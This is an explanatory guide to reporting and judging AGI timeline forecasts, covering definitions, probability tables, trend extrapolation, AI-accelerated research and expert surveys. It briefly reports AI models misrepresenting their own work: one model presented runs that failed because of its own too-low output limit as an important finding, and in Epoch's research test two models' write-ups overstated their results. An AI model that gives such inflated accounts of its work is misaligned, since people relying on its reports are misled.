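# Reporting and judging claims about when AGI will arrive

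## What a forecast of AGI contains

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Experts disagree about what exactly qualifies, and their estimates of when it will arrive, known as timelines, differ by decades. Some researchers think AGI had arrived by 2023, while others don't expect it until the middle of the century or later.

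AGI timelines are seldom passed on in full. Reporters and officials usually get a short version, such as "AGI is near", "AGI by 2027", or that people inside AI companies expect it soon. They then have to repeat the claim, act on it, or answer an interviewer who quotes it. Working out what the claim means is easier than judging whether it is true, and has to come first, because the short version usually leaves out the details needed to check it.

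A complete forecast has four parts: an event, the chances of it happening by various dates, the assumptions behind those chances, and a forecaster, meaning a particular person or panel at a particular time. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* supplies parts that were missing from a prediction by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, that "powerful AI" would arrive by early 2027. The post gives Anthropic some credit for predicting anything at all, but finds the prediction too loose to judge. It therefore offers an operational definition, one precise enough for observers to agree whether the event has happened, and puts the chance of meeting it by early 2027 at around 6%.

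### The event

The event causes the most trouble, since forecasters use one word for things that could arrive many years apart.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This definition is ambiguous in ways that affect the forecast date. "Most" could mean most jobs, most hours or most wages. A good deal of valuable work is physical, so on a literal reading AGI requires capable robots, which makes the date later. The charter also leaves open whether AGI must outperform average workers or the best in their trade. Someone who counts only desk work and only average workers will forecast a much earlier year than someone who reads the definition strictly.

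OpenAI does not keep to its charter's definition. Its website, under the heading *Our vision for the future of AGI*, defines the term as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which leaves out work and autonomy. The press made the same change early. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) quoted the charter's definition correctly and then said that OpenAI wanted to make machines smarter than people.

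A survey needs a more precise definition of AGI. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly collects forecasts from experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have a proven record of accuracy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its design. LEAP's AGI question, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), requires a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The question counts AGI as having arrived once more than half the panel agrees that such a system exists.

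Nearly every phrase there affects the date. Leaving out physical work makes it earlier, because robots aren't required. Including "every" occupation makes it later, since one profession that is hard to automate can delay it. The cost limit also makes it later, since an AI that drafts contracts superbly at ten times a lawyer's wage does not count. Neither does an AI that a company keeps to itself. The human standard is performance in 2025, so it doesn't rise if professionals get better at their jobs by using AI.

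Even this careful wording is not used consistently. In a footnote to the same post, the institute instead dates the event to the year when an AI product on the market first outperforms the best humans at nearly all desk-work tasks. That definition requires more skill but covers a narrower range of work, and it has no cost limit. Reports of the survey's date should use the event as worded in the question, not the footnote.

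The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses "AGI" in its charts for what it calls top-expert-dominating AI. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A commenter on a copy of the update asked whether that included visual and spatial work, such as a mechanical engineer's, and the reply was yes. As worded, the definition doesn't limit price or require release, so an extremely expensive system that its maker never released would qualify.

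The forecast with the higher bar gives the earlier date, although a bar set at the top experts should, by itself, give a later date than one set at the 90th percentile. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, gave an even chance of AI that dominates top experts by around the middle of 2029. LEAP's median expert, surveyed that April and May, named 2050, on the condition that AGI arrives this century. The missing limits on price and release could explain part of the gap, but probably not two decades of it. Most of it has to come from differences in what the forecasters expect of AI, so a reporter would be wrong to attribute it to "different definitions".

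The fourth use puts the date in the past. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in 2023 that the chatbots of the day had achieved the most important parts of AGI, by which they meant breadth. Older systems did one thing, such as playing chess or diagnosing bacterial infections. The new models handled almost any topic, many kinds of task, dozens of languages, and images as well as text, and they could pick up a task they had not been trained for from a description or a few examples. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admitted that the models invented court cases and made simple mistakes in arithmetic. They compared the models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although every later one outclasses it.

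On this view, a forecast can't answer "when will AGI arrive?" There may not be a date either, since Agüera y Arcas and Norvig regard general intelligence as a scorecard with many dimensions, not a single yes or no. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disagreed within days in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), which placed their essay in a long line of breathless predictions. Four academics (Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks) have since defended the position in a *Nature* commentary, arguing that by reasonable standards generally intelligent machines exist, as Daily Nous recounts in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

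### How the word slipped

Some of this confusion comes from the term's history. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese account of the argument over definitions, the physicist Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article about automated arms production and technological risk, but almost nobody noticed until around 2005. In 2001 a group of researchers wanted a book title that named the field's original ambition, because they felt that "artificial intelligence" had come to cover everything from chess programs to spam filters. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence", and the term came into common use.

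The people who gathered around the term "AGI" were outsiders. Ben Goertzel, one of the pioneers, recalls in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, *Scientific American*, September 2026) that in the lean years of the 1990s, anyone who talked about building real thinking machines passed for "a nutcase". The important word to them was "general". They expected machines to overtake people eventually, but Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point" on the way.

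Breadth and skill are separate measures. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, while the first large language models were broad but clumsy. *Position: Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, presents a framework that grades how widely a system performs separately from how well. In ordinary talk, people conflate the two. Agüera y Arcas complains to Musser that many people who now talk about AGI mean superintelligence, or else are asking whether the machine is conscious. The four definitions differ mostly in how much breadth and skill they require. Agüera y Arcas's definition requires mainly breadth, while the AI Futures Project's also requires the skill of the best people alive.

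Companies have also defined AGI in financial terms. Hanna and Bender's *The Myth of AGI* (2025) cites a leaked agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft tied AGI to a system's capacity to generate $100 billion in profit. Profit is measurable, but a company could reach that figure with a very narrow product or miss it with a very general one. Huxiu reports that a fixed term has since replaced the AGI trigger in OpenAI's contract. The principles OpenAI published in 2026 also put less emphasis on AGI than its charter did, as heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) observes. Yet when the company launched GPT-6 Astra that September, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the AGI era, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia announced that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition, a test or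 a threshold.

Hanna and Bender conclude that "AGI" has no precise meaning and that its definitions mostly suit whoever is trying to build it. That seems a fair description of launch events, but it is less fair to forecasters who have written down the event they are predicting. LEAP's panel can vote on whether its definition has been met, and Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage have listed ten demanding tasks, with success at eight to count as strong evidence of generality. People who think these are the wrong tests can still agree on whether a system has passed them. When a claim comes with no definition, the practical rule is to ask the speaker for one and, if they don't give one, to report that too. Supplying a definition for them, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, turns a vague statement into a specific one that they never made.

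### The assumptions and the forecaster

Some forecasts hold only if something else is true. LEAP's date of 2050 assumes that AGI comes before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Until August 2026, readers of the AI Futures Project's forecasts could not tell whether the dates allowed for events such as a government stepping in to slow the work. By the group's own account, its supplementary materials implied that they did, while some of its forecasters assumed the opposite. Its forecasts now assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, so someone who expects a slowdown could accept all of its dates on those terms and still expect AGI later.

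The forecaster matters because organisations rarely have one view. In January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for AGI was December 2030 and his colleague Eli Lifland's was January 2035, although the two had built their forecasting model together. Three months later, both medians were about a year and a half earlier. A sentence beginning "The AI Futures Project predicts" could therefore have given any of four dates in that period, each accurate for one person in one month. A panel's median is the middle of many answers, and it may not match the whole view of anyone on the panel.

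### The spread of chances

Headline writers cut the remaining part first. To illustrate it, suppose that in December 2026 a forecaster uses LEAP's definition of AGI, assumes that no government slows the work, and writes down these chances:

| When AGI arrives | Chance | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 15% | 15% |
| 2028 | 14% | 29% |
| 2029 | 11% | 40% |
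| 2030 | 9% | 49% |
| 2031 | 7% | 56% |
| 2032 to 2040 | 24% | 80% |
| Later or never | 20% | – |

The middle column is a probability distribution, so its entries add up to 100% across all possible outcomes, including the possibility that AGI never arrives. The right-hand column is a running total of the middle one.

The most likely single year, called the modal year, is 2027. Its probability is 15%, which leaves an 85% chance that AGI does not arrive that year. The row for 2032 to 2040 has a higher total probability, but it covers nine years at under 3% each.

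The median date is the date by which the forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of having arrived. The cumulative probability is 49% at the end of 2030 and 56% at the end of 2031, so the median falls in 2031, early in the year if the probability is spread evenly across the months. The forecast has no average date, because part of the 20% in the last row is the chance that AGI never arrives, and "never" cannot be averaged with dates.

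In this forecast, 2027 is the most likely year largely because AGI can arrive for the first time only once, so every later year gets a share of what is left. The numbers are not evidence that the forecaster sees something special about 2027. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2027, 85% of the original probability remains, and 2028 holds 14 points of that 85, or about 16%. The same calculation gives roughly 15% for 2029 and for 2030, and 14% for 2031. The forecaster therefore gives each year that begins without AGI about a one-in-seven chance of ending with it. The lead is also small, since moving one percentage point from 2027 to 2028 would make 2028 the modal year without changing the median.

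An assumption can change the median taken from the same table. If the forecaster is asked for a date on the condition that AGI arrives by 2040, the last row drops out and only the other 80 points count. The median is then the date by which the running total reaches 40 points, which is the end of 2029. That is more than a year earlier than the median without the condition, though the forecaster's views haven't changed.

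Whether to believe these chances depends on the forecaster's calibration, which is how closely their stated chances match outcomes. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 15% chance each, about 15% of them happen. AGI's arrival is one event, so it cannot alone settle whether a forecaster is well calibrated. Someone who gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving in 2027, more than in any other single year, could be well calibrated whether or not it arrives then. Evidence of calibration has to come from their other forecasts, on questions that have already been resolved.

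If a report repeats only "2027", readers cannot tell that the forecaster thought the year would probably pass without AGI, or that they gave a one-in-five chance to AGI coming after 2040 or not at all. The report also omits the definition of AGI and the assumption about governments. A later update can add another error. Suppose a second reporter asks the same forecaster for a median, hears "2031", looks up the earlier story and writes that the expert has pushed AGI back by four years, even though nothing in the table has changed. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) criticizes several news outlets for making this kind of mistake with real forecasts. The group had lengthened its timelines somewhat, but the outlets measured the change by comparing an old modal year with newer figures of another type.

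## Why experts who see the same evidence give different dates

Different definitions of AGI explain only part of the two-decade gap between LEAP's median expert and Kokotajlo, and sharing more information might not close the rest. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), concludes that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different views about timelines. Language models drafted most of the report, and the researchers checked it.

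In August 2026, three forecasters at the AI Futures Project used the same model but gave different dates for the Automated Coder, their name for the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists their median dates as November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. They differed far more about how late it might come. Kokotajlo was 90% confident that it would arrive by April 2030, while Lifland was 90% confident that it would arrive by October 2070.

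Experts who see the same evidence can give different dates because they disagree about how far test scores carry over to real work, which trend to extend, and whether AI is already speeding up AI research. Any one of these disagreements can change a forecast by years.

### How far test scores carry over to real work

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes this score as above what an earlier trend would have predicted. But within a week Epoch published the results of giving six models tasks from its own work and grading them by hand against the standard it expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met that standard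 on any task.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the index. The index scores therefore don't reflect a large difference in how useful the models were to Epoch. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings in their own results. They also preferred their own output to better human work. But two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

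A score of 65% means that the work satisfied 65% of the items on a marking sheet, and those may be the easy ones. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn against reading such a score as "65% of the way to automation" when they describe an October round with earlier models. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. A human employee who handed in that work would have to redo it, even if everything else was right.

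The same marking scheme can hide how suddenly a task becomes automatable. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the trial because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. An optimist can therefore take a score in the 80s to mean that a task will soon be automatable. A sceptic can reply that the last items on the marking sheet need judgement, and that nobody knows how long it will take before AI can do them.

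Results on the Remote Labor Index support the optimist. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025 to measure how often AI agents, given real paid freelance projects, produce work at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent then scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 running at high effort.

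That is a sixteenfold rise in 13 months, on work that people had paid for. It doesn't mean that AI can do 41% of remote jobs. The other two leading models in Anthropic's comparison, its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%, so using either of them would roughly halve the figure. Freelance projects also usually come with a brief and an end point, which salaried jobs often lack.

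The two results suggest that AI is improving very quickly at work that someone has already specified but remains unreliable at deciding what the work should be. People who accept this can still disagree about how much the failures matter. Ethan Mollick, who writes about the use of AI at work, tried Fable 5.2 before its release. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) calls the model "almost" AGI, defining AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. Mollick says this definition leaves out most actual jobs, because using a computer is only part of them. Epoch tested the same model that month and would not have accepted its work from an employee.

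Even within software, how capable an AI appears depends heavily on the type of task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures an AI's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the AI completes at a given success rate. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the time horizon at 50% success is around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and inexpensive to check than on METR's own set of tasks. On a random sample of AI companies' internal tasks, it is two or three times shorter than on METR's. The same AI's time horizon therefore differs by a factor of 40 to 60 between the most and least favourable kinds of work. A forecaster who extrapolates from the wrong kind of task will be years out, even if the trend holds.

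### Which trend to extend

To get a date from a trend, a forecaster has to decide what to measure, how fast it is growing and what value counts as arrival. The AI Futures Project has used three measures to predict when the Automated Coder will arrive: the time horizon, "coding uplift" (the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers) and the revenue of the leading AI company.

**Time horizon.** Outsiders can examine the tests behind this measure, but nobody knows how long a task an AI must handle before it can replace a company's programmers, so forecasters have to guess. Lifland and colleagues doubt that any finite length would be enough. In April 2026, after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo cut the requirement from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year, with 80% success. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* also reports that Kokotajlo cut the estimated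 doubling time from five and a half months to four. At that pace, reducing the requirement to a third brings the forecast date forward by about six months, even if no new model has appeared.

Estimates of the growth rate depend on which years they cover. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days over the longer record. Eight doublings would take about 20 months longer at the slowest of these rates than at the fastest.

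The starting point has become uncertain too. METR estimated that Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long they would take a person. The interval covers more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at Kokotajlo's rate. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

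Revenue is easier to count, and customers usually stop paying for tools that don't work. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 then complete. Combined growth could rise this way even if neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sped up. OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined rate moves towards tenfold as Anthropic becomes a larger share of the total. A forecaster also has to guess how much a company will be earning when it has just automated coding, which is no easier than guessing a time horizon.

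Lifland and colleagues prefer coding uplift as a measure because they are less uncertain about the level it must reach. Their simple version uses only three numbers, and anyone can check the arithmetic.

An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the model tracks the excess over 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were an uplift of 2x, an excess that doubles every five months, and an Automated Coder at 20x. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log2(19), or about 4.25 doublings, and at five months each the wait is 21 months, which gives May 2028. For other inputs, the rule is:

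months to wait = doubling time × log2[(uplift at arrival − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1)]

Changing one number at a time shows which ones matter:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of the excess | Uplift at arrival | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 2x | 10 months | 20x | 42 months | Early 2030 |
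| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 months | September 2028 |

The finishing line matters least. Raising it from 20x to 32x, the median in the group's full model, adds less than four months because the excess is growing so fast by then. The doubling time matters most and is the hardest input to observe, because estimating it requires two good measurements of uplift and barely one exists.

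Estimates of today's uplift vary widely. A METR experiment with software developers found a speed-up of only 1.04x to 1.2x. METR (2026) thinks this is probably too low, because many developers who didn't want to work without AI refused to take part. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not time people reliably when they ran several AI agents at once. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculates that if the code is of the same quality and wordiness as before, standard economic models all imply that coding agents more than double a researcher's output, but notes that others at METR disagree. Anthropic staff gave an average estimate of 4x in an internal survey.

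Suppose one expert trusts the staff survey and expects the excess to double every 3.5 months. The formula then puts the arrival of the Automated Coder nine months after August 2026, in mid-2027. If another expert trusts the top of METR's experimental range, 1.2x, and expects the excess to double every ten months, the formula gives early 2032. Both experts use the same model and definition, and neither has chosen an unreasonable number.

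In August, Kokotajlo got very similar dates from the three measures, which the group found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker support than it sounds, because Kokotajlo had guessed the inputs for all three. The group acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously favoured values that fit what they already believed.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The simple uplift model assumes a constant doubling time. If AI helps build better AI, which then helps even more, growth should get faster and the model's dates will be too late. Disagreement about this effect moved forecasts more than any other dispute in late 2026, largely because of one investigation.

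METR staff spent 11 weeks between August and October examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the METR staff were confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the explanation.

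The headline figure rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, and different ways of handling the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that unreleased models support a faster pace. The public models alone could suggest a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but he argues that the internal ones rule this out.

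METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's investigators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. The redactions cover the reasons for crediting AI with the speed-up, so the 80% is a judgement that readers must take on trust. METR deserves some of that trust because it disclosed the redactions and their importance. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and even the METR and Anthropic researchers who saw it remained unsure what to make of it.

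Anthropic had already described one internal number, its speed-up from AI, in two ways. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company's public account in August put the speed-up at less than double, while the private version of the same document said it was plausible that the speed-up had passed that mark. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. After the investigation came out, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that opened by saying Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The opening line omits the restriction to well-specified tasks and the range from 1.3 to 3.

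Experts' reactions to METR's findings depended on what they had expected. Mowshowitz had already assumed something similar and made only minor changes. The AI Futures Project took METR's figures to imply that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November, but even its most aggressive forecast in August had given that less than a 4% chance. Five days after METR published, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) replaced their August dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expected an AI that outperforms a team of the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI, their version of AGI, before 2028 at 35% to 65%. They assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown.

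*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) sets out why a mere doubling in the pace of AI progress would matter so much. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and saw only the public version. AI progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. If each contributed half of past progress, and computing power keeps growing as before, methods must improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, the pace of improvement in methods rises with the square root of labour, so tripling that pace takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range at this step is four to nine times. It rises to perhaps ten, very uncertainly, because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner and the remaining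 ones take more work.

The argument is sound, but the squaring magnifies any error in the starting figure. If the pace is 1.3 times the old one, the low end of METR's range, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the same steps require researchers to work only a little over twice as fast, before the allowance for harder ideas. That is close to the uplift that Kokotajlo, who forecasts a short timeline, had assumed for programmers in August. METR's range therefore implies anything from roughly what he already believed to an uplift large enough to justify discarding his forecast.

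Google DeepMind examined its own progress in October and found no significant speed-up. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), the company's internal capability index rose at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. When its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, the company credited more computing power and investment in the organisation. Yet The News International reported that, in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

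These statements may not contradict each other. Google's position could have changed in the weeks between them, or "a major factor" could mean only that AI now does a lot of the work. AI could also have sped up Anthropic's research but not Google's. A reporter who has only one of the two Google statements will give a misleading account of what the company believes. Reporters can resolve the discrepancy by asking whether the index has departed from its trend since October.

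In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested the narrower question of whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence that models can invent such a method.

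Epoch's result is compatible with METR's. Epoch tested AI working alone on a new idea, while METR measured a company where people supply many of the ideas and AI can write the code and run the experiments. AI could double the pace of such a company without inventing anything important. The disagreement is about what comes next. The speed-up will level off if human ideas become the bottleneck, but it will compound if AI learns to supply them. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz points out, so outside experts have the least evidence on this point.

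### What to ask the expert

An expert who gives a date can usually say what it depends on when asked. A good way to find out is to change one assumption at a time and ask whether the date would move. For example, suppose AI turned out to be as good at open-ended office work as it is on benchmarks, or coding uplift doubled every ten months instead of every five, or AI were adding nothing to the pace of research. The change that moves the date furthest shows which dispute matters most to that expert, and that dispute belongs in the story next to the date.

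It also helps to ask experts what observation would change their minds. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is a good example. The writer doubts the claim, but the rest of the title commits them to radically shorter timelines if it is true. Someone with long timelines might name a model that meets Epoch's employee standard on open-ended research, or a second company where outside investigators find what METR found at Anthropic. Someone with short timelines might name a year in which measured uplift barely changed.

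Experts should state what would change their forecast as precisely as the forecast. Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasts of a distant AGI would need revising once AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own. Redwood Research's figures suggest that AI may already be able to do this for projects that are easy to check, but it may not yet be able to for the messier work inside companies. An expert who proposes this test should say which kind of project counts, or both sides will be able to claim that the result supports them.

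## Reading a survey of expert forecasts

A reporter who cites a survey doesn't have to pick one expert over another, because the organisers have combined hundreds of answers into a single date. But that date reflects the organisers' choices as well as the experts' opinions. Before repeating it, a reporter should find out who answered, what event the question described, what form the question took, what respondents had to assume, and how the organisers combined the answers. Each of these can move the date by years, and some have moved it by decades.

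### Who answered

In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control) asked attendees for the year by which AGI would have a 50% chance of existing. The survey defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. The organisers published the answers of the 59 attendees who agreed to share them, all leaders or prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields. The median answer was 2033, half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and the latest was 2045.

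The summit's attendees will tend to give early dates, because someone who expects AGI in 2090 has little reason to build a career around its dangers and is unlikely to attend. Some researchers also objected that the guest list favoured one school of thought within AI safety. The survey is still useful, but "AI experts expect AGI by 2033" would be a misleading headline for it.

Asking different groups the same questions gives stronger evidence that the choice of experts matters. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018, one of them devoted to human-level AI. People at that conference gave earlier dates and were less uncertain about them, and the choice of conference had a statistically significant effect on every forecast. An earlier, well-known survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had a similar weakness.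 According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), 72 of that survey's 170 respondents came from a conference on AGI, and only 29 were among the 100 most cited AI researchers.

LEAP's organisers recruited more widely, and by November 2025 they had 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that differences between these professions' forecasts were small and rarely statistically significant. So a panel's mix of professions may matter less than whether its members come from a community that already has a view about AGI.

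A large sample can still be biased, because the people who reply may differ from those who don't. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe what was then the largest survey of AI researchers, with 2,778 respondents. They had emailed about 18,500 working addresses, so only 15% of the researchers took part. They kept the invitation vague so that it wouldn't mainly attract people with strong opinions, and they paid people for answering. They found no sign of a large bias, though they could only check for differences they had data on.

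Grace and colleagues gave most questions to only some of the respondents, to keep the survey short. Their best-known date, 2047, comes from 1,714 people, so it is wrong to attribute it to all 2,778 respondents.

### What event the question described

That survey took place in October 2023, so its forecasts are now out of date. It is still the clearest example of how much a question's wording can affect forecasts, because Grace and colleagues asked about human-level AI in two ways and got answers 69 years apart.

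One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other was about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both were about whether this was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. A job is largely a collection of tasks, so a machine that can do every task ought to be able to do every job, and the two dates should be close.

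| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |
| People who answered in 2023 | 1,714 | 774 |

Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap. They assigned people to the questions at random, so a difference between the two groups is unlikely to explain it. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon's work may make full automation seem further off. Some people may also have ignored the instruction about adoption.

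The survey also produced a third answer. In the peer-reviewed version, published in October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues also describe asking researchers what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. Extending that rate gave a median of 19 years for a given area to reach human level. The direct questions gave 24 years for all tasks and 93 for all occupations. A journalist could honestly report either "AI will beat us at everything by 2047" or "jobs are safe until the next century" from the same survey, which is a good reason to print both dates.

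Summaries of a survey often separate its dates from its definitions, so the safest source for a definition is the questionnaire itself. The RAND report by Sarma and colleagues explains the later date for full automation of labour by saying that it requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey question specified that deployment was not required. Another chapter of the report describes high-level machine intelligence as doing "most human professions" as well as a typical human, which is the definition from Müller and Bostrom's survey. That is a much lower bar than doing every task better and more cheaply, so a reader of that chapter would attach 2047 to an easier event.

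A small change in the level of capability being forecast can move the predicted date a great deal. In the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the median forecast gave AI a 50% chance of being able to automate 90% of human tasks within 25 years, and the same chance of being able to automate 99% within 50 years.

Some survey results cited in stories about timelines aren't about dates. The usual example comes from AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In its survey, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* gives the number of respondents as 475, of whom 67% were academics and 19% worked in companies.

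The 76% figure concerns which method will lead to AGI, so it is compatible with almost any timeline. A researcher who expects a new method next year and AGI soon afterwards could agree with the majority. Another who thinks scaling will work, but not until 2060, would be in the minority. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, narrows the question from all current approaches to language models, although the article itself uses the broader wording. The report came out in March 2025, and it is unclear how much of companies' work since then its respondents would call a current approach.

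### Whether the question asked for a year or a probability

Survey organisers commonly ask experts about timing in one of two ways. They fix the probability and ask for a year ("By when is there a 50% chance?"), or fix the year and ask for a probability ("How likely is it within 20 years?"). An expert with settled, consistent beliefs would give matching answers to both.

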